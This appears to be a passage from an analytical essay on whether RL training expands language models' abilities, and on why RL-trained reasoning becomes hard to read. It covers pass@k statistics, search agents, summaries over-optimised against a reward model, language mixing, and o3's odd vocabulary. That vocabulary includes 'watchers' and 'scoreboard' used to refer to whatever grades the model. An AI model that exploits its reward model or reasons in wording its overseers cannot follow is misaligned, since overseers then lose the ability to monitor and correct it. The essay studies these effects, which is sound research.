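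Average scores over 16 samples per problem rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. These averages don't show which problems the starting model could solve with more attempts, since its true success rate on a problem it failed all 16 times could still be as high as 17%.

Part of the gain on logic puzzles also comes from a change of format. The starting model was told to put its answers between special tags but consistently put them in a box, as is common in mathematics, so it scored badly even on simple algebra and arithmetic. After training, it used the tags and achieved high accuracy on these tasks.

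Formatting alone could produce a gain of this size. Suppose a model reaches the right answer 70% of the time but uses the requested tags in only 10% of its answers. If correctness and formatting are independent, its score is 7%. Training that only teaches it to use the tags would raise the score by 63 points. If it initially used the tags in one answer in 1,000, it would have less than a 5% chance of scoring even once in 64 attempts. The puzzle would then look unsolvable for the starting model, even though the model usually reached the right answer.

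Researchers can check for the effect of the tags by scoring the same answers leniently, as Du and colleagues did. *Scaling Up RL* gives the overall gain without separating this effect from that of better reasoning. It also reports that the trained model often made no meaningful progress on harder groups of puzzles, such as games and abstract pattern tasks, and attributes this to missing skills or background knowledge.

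### Search agents with more than one chance to search

Zhai and colleagues argue that the results from mathematics do not carry over to agents, models that can act and receive new information before answering. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions from HotPotQA, a dataset whose questions require information from two documents. The model could make up to five searches of ten paragraphs, two of which were relevant. In "bridge" questions, it needs the first result to write the second query. For example, it must find out who directed a film before it can search for the director's nationality.

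Zhai and colleagues measured pass@$(k, T)$, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to $T$ rounds of search. With 64 attempts and five rounds, the starting model solved 77 of 100 bridge questions and the RL-trained model solved 81. The RL-trained model solved five questions that the starting model missed and failed on one that the starting model had solved. They call this a genuine expansion of what the agent can do.

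The difference is small enough to be chance. With six questions changing hands, an exact two-sided sign test gives

$$p = 2 \times \frac{1 + 6}{2^6} \approx 0.22.$$

If neither model had an advantage, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time.

A second batch of attempts from the starting model would also have solved some questions that the first batch missed. The starting model's score rose from 67.5% at 16 attempts to 77% at 64, or almost five questions for each doubling. If the rise slowed a little, another 64 attempts would have added three or four questions. By the same reasoning, the first batch would have solved three or four that the second missed. After training, the model solved five questions that the starting model had missed and failed one that the starting model had solved. Six differences are about what one would expect from sampling the same model twice,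 though the five-to-one split is less even than expected.

The starting model's success rate on any one of the five gained questions could still be as high as 4.6%. A question counts as gained even if the RL-trained model solved it only once. For the difference on a single question to be statistically significant at the 5% level, the RL-trained model would need at least six successes in 64 attempts, compared with none for the starting model.

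Zhai and colleagues also found five gains and one loss on "comparison" questions, where the agent can write both queries from the question alone. Pooling these with the bridge questions gives ten gains and two losses ($p \approx 0.04$). This is some evidence of a real difference, but it comes from one training run. A checkpoint from 150 steps earlier scored 83 on comparison questions and 78 on bridge questions, only one question above the starting model in each group.

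The results on comparison questions also show a problem with the limit on search rounds. Zhai and colleagues prove that allowing more rounds can't reduce success if an agent that would have answered early still does so. Yet the starting model's single-attempt accuracy fell from 31.6% with two rounds to 18.6% with five. Each figure is an average over 6,400 attempts, so the drop is far too large to be due to chance. The limit must have changed how the agent behaved or finished. With one round, the starting model solved 84 comparison questions, two more than with five, so it could solve some of the questions it failed with five.

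On bridge questions, training lowered single-attempt accuracy from 36.3% to 33.5% but raised the score at 64 attempts. More varied outputs could explain both changes. If the single-attempt success rate on a hard question rises from 0.5% to 2%, the chance of solving it within 64 attempts rises from 27% to 73%, but average accuracy barely changes. A higher sampling temperature might have had a similar effect on the starting model. Zhai and colleagues tested only a temperature of 0.7, and they list comparing temperatures among the most important next experiments.

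### Where the agents' novelty lies

Zhai and colleagues also measured the starting model's perplexity on 200 successful attempts by the RL-trained model. Perplexity was 2.07 for the search queries and 3.08 for the reasoning. They conclude that training mainly changed how the agent uses what it finds and had less effect on what it searches for.

This comparison lacks a baseline. Reasoning may be less predictable than queries even in the starting model's own attempts, because a query often repeats names from the question, while a thought can take many forms. A perplexity of 3.08 corresponds to about 1.12 nats per token, but the estimated KL divergence from the starting model during training was only about 0.03 to 0.08 nats per token. If these figures also apply to the 200 attempts, more than 90% of the reasoning's surprisal would remain even if the two models were identical.

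Zhai and colleagues gave each model the search results from the other's successful attempts and asked for an answer. With the starting model's search results, the starting model answered 10 of 77 questions correctly and the RL-trained model answered 11. With the RL-trained model's search results, both answered 12 of 81 correctly. The two models never differed by more than one answer, so this test also can't show whether searching or reasoning improved.

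The queries themselves looked much more novel, since 83.9% of the RL-trained model's query sequences did not appear in the starting model's attempts. The figure was 97.7% for a model given supervised training on expert examples instead of RL.

A second batch from the starting model could also look mostly new by the same measure. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next item is new is the share of the sample made up of items seen exactly once. If, for illustration, 30 of the starting model's sequences appeared exactly once in its 64 attempts, about 30/64, or 47%, of further attempts would use an unseen sequence. Another batch of 64 attempts would then contain about 30 unseen sequences among roughly 40 different ones, or 75%.

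The supervised model's higher figure does not indicate greater ability. The model solved 73 bridge questions, four fewer than the starting model, and wrote only about 15 different query sequences per question. The expert examples it was trained on used the exact titles of the relevant paragraphs as queries. A model that does the same can produce many unseen strings while still using the ordinary strategy of searching for one fact and then the other.

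Zhai and colleagues' reading of the five gained questions also suggests that RL training changed how the model carried out a familiar strategy. The starting model usually found the right information in its first search but failed to turn it into a useful second query. The RL-trained model ran an almost identical first search, but it wrote less between the two searches and copied the key name instead of paraphrasing it.

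They describe the overall effect as both an expansion of capability and a reweighting of existing strategies. These descriptions are consistent only if "expansion" means solving more problems within a fixed number of attempts. If the success rate on a question rises from 0.1% to 5%, the model goes from usually failing to usually solving it within 64 attempts, without needing a new strategy.

Their stricter formal definition of expansion requires a question that the starting model cannot solve with any number of attempts. Reweighting outputs that the starting model can already produce does not meet that definition, and 64 failed attempts cannot show that it is met. The evidence is compatible with reweighting that makes a few rare successes more frequent, but the sample is too small to show even that with confidence.

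### The cases compared

| Case | Raw impression | Result after correction | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24, Qwen2.5-7B (Yue and colleagues) | RL makes the model much better at competition mathematics | The base model also solved all 19 problems that the RL-trained model solved | Whether longer training or partial rewards would add problems |
| 29 GSM8K problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (Du and colleagues) | All 29 changed from wrong to right | The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts | The problems were easy, with 23.5% success per attempt before training |
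| Logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (*Scaling Up RL*) | Average score rose by 54.8 points | An unknown part of the gain came from using the requested answer tags | How many puzzles the starting model could solve with lenient scoring and more attempts |
| Manufactoria HAS, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 (Sun and colleagues) | Success rose from zero to nearly 100% | Average success before training was below about 0.023%, so a practically unavailable ability became reliable | Whether the method was new, or only its use in an unfamiliar language |
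| Bridge questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (Zhai and colleagues) | Five questions gained and one lost | The split is compatible with chance ($p \approx 0.22$) | Whether more questions, training runs and temperatures would confirm a gain |
| Search queries, same models | 83.9% of query sequences were new | Many would probably also be new in a second batch from the starting model | How much of the 83.9% would remain after subtracting that baseline |

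## RL-trained text that stops reading like ordinary language

In the perplexity studies, the base model could predict RL-trained reasoning about as well as its own, or better. But some training makes a model write misspelt slang, switch languages mid-answer or use ordinary words in unusual senses. A base model would probably give such text a low probability even after a correction for length, so low likelihood looks like stronger evidence of novelty here than in the earlier cases. It may well reflect a real change, but that change can be confined to the wording.

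### Over-optimised summaries

In an early example, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, then used reinforcement learning to raise a language model's scores on it. Their base model had already had supervised training on Reddit summaries. They varied the strength of the KL penalty to produce a series of models at different distances from this base model.

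Human labellers liked the summaries better after light optimisation. With further optimisation, they liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually their preferences fell as its predictions rose. The published examples of this over-optimisation come from a model with a KL divergence of 250. One summarises a post about a fridge that a landlord had left broken for a month. It begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ends with a plea for help. The phrase "negatively effecting" and variants of "thoghtwise" recur in summaries of posts about gymnastics, old scars and a roommate's rent.

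Stiennon and colleagues did not publish the surprisal of these samples, but its average must be at least the divergence, which is 250 nats if the figure is in nats. Spread over the task's limit of 48 tokens, that is 5.2 nats per token, or a perplexity of about 180. Suppose the tokens in the base model's own summaries average 2 nats each, with a standard deviation of 2. A 48-token summary would then have a surprisal of about 96 nats, with a standard deviation of about 14, and the over-optimised ones would lie 11 standard deviations above the mean. Both the typicality test and the per-token test would flag them.

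However, the model was still summarising posts. Stiennon and colleagues describe the samples as low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, but say they keep the rough gist. That overstates how much some of the summaries keep. One post was about a password left on a work computer and a replacement who watched Netflix all day, but its summary mentions neither the password nor Netflix.

Some of the divergence in this project was also unnecessary. At the same average reward, best-of-$n$ selection and reinforcement learning gave summaries of similar quality, but the RL-trained models had moved further from the base model. The largest $n$ was 2,048, for which the divergence from the base model is at most 6.6 nats.

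### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, was trained by applying reinforcement learning to the base model without supervised training first. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but that its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the base model's training text, which was mostly in those two languages. The reward depended only on the answer and a required format, so it did not discourage switching languages.

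When DeepSeek trained R1 itself, it added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. An answer that is 5% Chinese when it should be in English scores 0.95 instead of 1. This looks negligible beside the full point for a correct answer, but GRPO divides each answer's distance from the group's average reward by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that all 16 answers in a group are correct and 15 are entirely in English. The remaining answer then has an advantage of

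$$-\sqrt{15} \approx -3.9,$$

whether it is 5% Chinese or 50%. On problems that the model always solves, language may be the only difference left for training to act on.

DeepSeek tested the extra reward on a smaller model distilled from R1. Without the reward, the share of words in the target language fell gradually during training. With it, the share stayed stable, math accuracy was about the same, and programming accuracy was slightly lower. Mixing languages therefore gave that model little or no advantage. The drop in programming accuracy might mean that some language switches were useful, or only that any extra reward weakens the training toward correct answers.

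DeepSeek measured the share of words in each language but published no base-model likelihoods for the mixed text. The effect on likelihood could be modest. For example, a 5,000-token answer might average 0.4 nats per token, with a standard deviation of 1 nat per token, or 71 nats for the whole answer. If the base model gives each switch to Chinese a probability of one in 1,000, 20 switches add 138 nats, about two standard deviations. But after the first switch, the base model has mixed text in its context and may give each later switch a probability of one in 20. The 20 switches then add only 64 nats, and the perplexity rises from 1.49 to 1.51.

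### Unusual vocabulary in o3 and later models

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported strange vocabulary in the reasoning of OpenAI's model o3. One fragment reads "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". OpenAI has not released o3's base model, so outsiders cannot use it to compute the likelihood of such text. The evidence consists of examples and word counts.

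The counts mattered in a dispute in the comments on a post on the forum LessWrong, *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought*. One participant suspected that the published fragments were rare, perhaps one in a thousand. Others replied that the 2025 study had compared word frequencies with those of ordinary web text, printed randomly chosen transcripts alongside the selected ones, and found the odd words on science questions too. The first participant then agreed that the words were very common but still doubted how much they revealed about other models.

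In March 2026, Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI tracked three less conspicuous words through part of o3's reinforcement learning. The model rarely wrote "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator" in its reasoning early on, but it came to use all three more often, and increasingly to refer to something outside the scenario in the prompt, such as whatever might be checking or grading the answer. Finding these changes of meaning took extensive reading by hand, whereas nonsensical runs of "disclaim" and "illusions" are easy to notice. A word count would miss a change of meaning if the word's frequency stayed the same.

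Language mixing has also reappeared. GPT-5.3-Codex is a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. Its system card, as quoted in the comments on *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought*, reports that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script. The figure for GPT-5 was 0.016%. In 5,000 tokens of reasoning, that is about 28 tokens instead of one. These figures compare two finished products, so they don't show that reinforcement learning alone caused the increase.

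Other studies score legibility directly. Jose (2025) reported illegible reasoning from DeepSeek and Qwen models, but participants in the same discussion disputed the result. One had read hundreds of transcripts from open models without finding anything similar. Some blamed badly configured servers for the garbled text, although a defender of the study said Jose had shown in a reply that this explanation was insufficient.

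Legibility scores are also hard to compare. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that earlier work defines the term inconsistently. Kirchner and colleagues measured how well a weak verifier could reject bad answers, Emmons and colleagues asked an AI judge whether a human could follow the text, and Bhambri and colleagues asked humans. None of these methods measures base-model surprisal. A page of garbled website code may be easy for a base model to predict but impossible for a person to follow.

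### Why a word count is better evidence than one transcript

Suppose a base model writes a certain word once in a million tokens and its RL-trained version writes it once in a thousand. A 5,000-token transcript from the RL-trained model contains the word about five times. If the base model gives each use the word's average probability, each adds 13.8 nats, or 69 nats in total. Under the same assumptions as in the language example, 69 nats is about one standard deviation, so neither total surprisal nor perplexity would single out the transcript.

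Across 100 transcripts, the RL-trained model would write the word about 500 times on average, and the base model 0.5 times. This comparison is much clearer than the likelihood of a single sequence because it pools every output that contains the word and ignores the rest of the text. It also compares the two models, while a single likelihood describes only one.

Uses of a word tend to cluster, and one transcript stuck in a loop could supply all 500, so it is safer to count the transcripts that contain the word at least once. If 60 of 100 RL-trained transcripts contain it and none of 100 base transcripts does, the probability of a split this uneven by chance is about $10^{-24}$. Researchers usually choose the word after noticing it, but multiplying by 150,000 possible words to correct for this still leaves a probability below $10^{-18}$.

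The base model's transcripts should answer the same prompts. Web text is a weaker baseline because a model reasoning about a test will use words such as "grader" more often than they appear on the average website. Comparing stages of training, as Schoen and Nitishinskaya did, avoids this problem, although a model at an early stage of reinforcement learning already differs slightly from the base model.

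The typicality and per-token tests would give mixed results for these transcripts. Rare words and familiar words used in unfamiliar senses raise surprisal, while loops lower it, so a transcript with both could look unremarkable. The tests should work best on short texts like the over-optimised summaries, in which nearly every phrase is odd.

### Competing explanations

One explanation is that strange wording is useful shorthand, but abbreviations can take more tokens than the full words. DeepSeek-V3.2 was trained with a penalty for long reasoning, and *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* describes how it drops verbs and spaces as it works through logic puzzles about events named after animals. It also abbreviates the names, as people do in quick notes, but "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two. Restoring the full words in one passage shortened it from 92 tokens to 89.

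A Chinese phrase in one transcript supports this reading. The model wrote 也不知到 instead of the correct 也不知道. The last characters sound alike, so people who type Chinese by pronunciation can easily pick the wrong one. A language model does not type, so it probably learned the mistake from human text. If so, the base model had seen the phrase or something like it before, even though it is incorrect Chinese in an English solution.

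This is decent evidence against a newly invented code, at least in this model. It is weaker evidence against shorthand in general, because the token comparison covered a short passage and restored only the abbreviated words. Dropping verbs may still have saved tokens.

Strange wording may also be a by-product of training, with no advantage over ordinary wording. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* treats the model's oddities as one of many cases of over-optimisation, which happens when an optimiser is stronger than the reward or environment it learns from and exploits the gaps. The summaries fit this description well because the reward model gave high scores to text that people disliked.

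Wording can drift even when the reward is indifferent to it. As an illustration, suppose that each training step moves the log-odds of a filler word up or down by 0.05 at random. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, after which the standard deviation of the total change would be

$$0.05 \times \sqrt{10{,}400} \approx 5.1,$$

enough to make a rare word about 160 times as common. A KL penalty would normally resist such drift. But *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. Over 400 steps, the standard deviation is only 1, so the penalty would have acted on a much smaller change each time. Real updates are not purely random, and very rare words hardly ever appear in the samples that training learns from, so this shows only that drift needs no benefit to sustain it.

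In the discussion on LessWrong, one of the researchers who studied o3 says that reinforcement learning for capabilities gradually changed the meanings of words, while repeated strings such as "disclaim disclaim" came mostly from later safety training, which included supervised training on the reasoning itself. If that is right, the reinforcement learning that improved o3's problem-solving was not the main source of its strangest text.

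Another participant objects that models from other companies, some of them more capable than o3, write much more legibly, which suggests that o3's illegibility comes from something particular to OpenAI's training. The researcher replies that those companies may have trained their models' reasoning to be readable. Neither side can settle this from published transcripts, because most companies do not disclose enough about how they train their models.

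A third possibility is that the words do nothing. In one transcript, a model wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times before it escaped the loop, which would be a very inefficient way to compute anything. "Watchers" and "scoreboard", by contrast, came to refer to something fairly consistently. Apollo also reported that GPT-5.3-Codex's non-English words often made sense as substitutes for English ones, although they were more frequent when the reasoning had degenerated into loops.

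A word can have a meaning without being useful to the model, because an English synonym might have worked as well. A word that arose by accident could also become useful later, so evidence about its origin does not establish whether it is useful now. The direct test is to replace the odd words with plain equivalents, let the model continue, and see whether accuracy falls. DeepSeek's experiment with the language reward comes close to this test, but it changed the training rather than the text.

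### New wording and new strategies

The chain rule for strategies separates these changes. If training makes a model write half its algebra in Chinese but leaves the frequency of every method unchanged, the strategy term is zero and all of the divergence is within the classes. That is roughly what happened to the summaries, if we count any attempt to condense a post as one strategy.

The opposite case is the earlier example of a model that always solves a problem by geometry, though its base model almost never would. The model's approach is new for practical purposes, even if every sentence reads like an ordinary textbook.

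Sometimes an ordinary word accompanies a change of approach. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a sudden rise in R1-Zero's use of "wait" and interprets it as a distinct change in how the model reasons. In the published example, the model writes "wait" several times while working on an equation, then starts again from the first line. The rise is good evidence that the wording changed. To show that checking became more common, researchers would have to count the answers in which the model actually reworks a step, since Zhang and colleagues found that forcing "Wait" into a base model's answers made them worse.

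If transcripts are hard to follow, one could have another model rewrite them in plain English, mix them with similar rewrites of the base model's answers, and sort them all by method. Scoring each original transcript and its plain version under the base model would also give a rough estimate of how much surprisal comes from the wording. If a transcript has a surprisal of 2,700 nats and a plain version of the same length has 1,350, about half of the original surprisal came from the wording.

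The rewriting model must not improve the argument. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* warns that a passage can be coherent from step to step and still omit critical reasoning that only a strong model can supply. A strong rewriter might fill such a gap without marking it, and researchers would then credit the RL-trained model with a method that was missing from its text.
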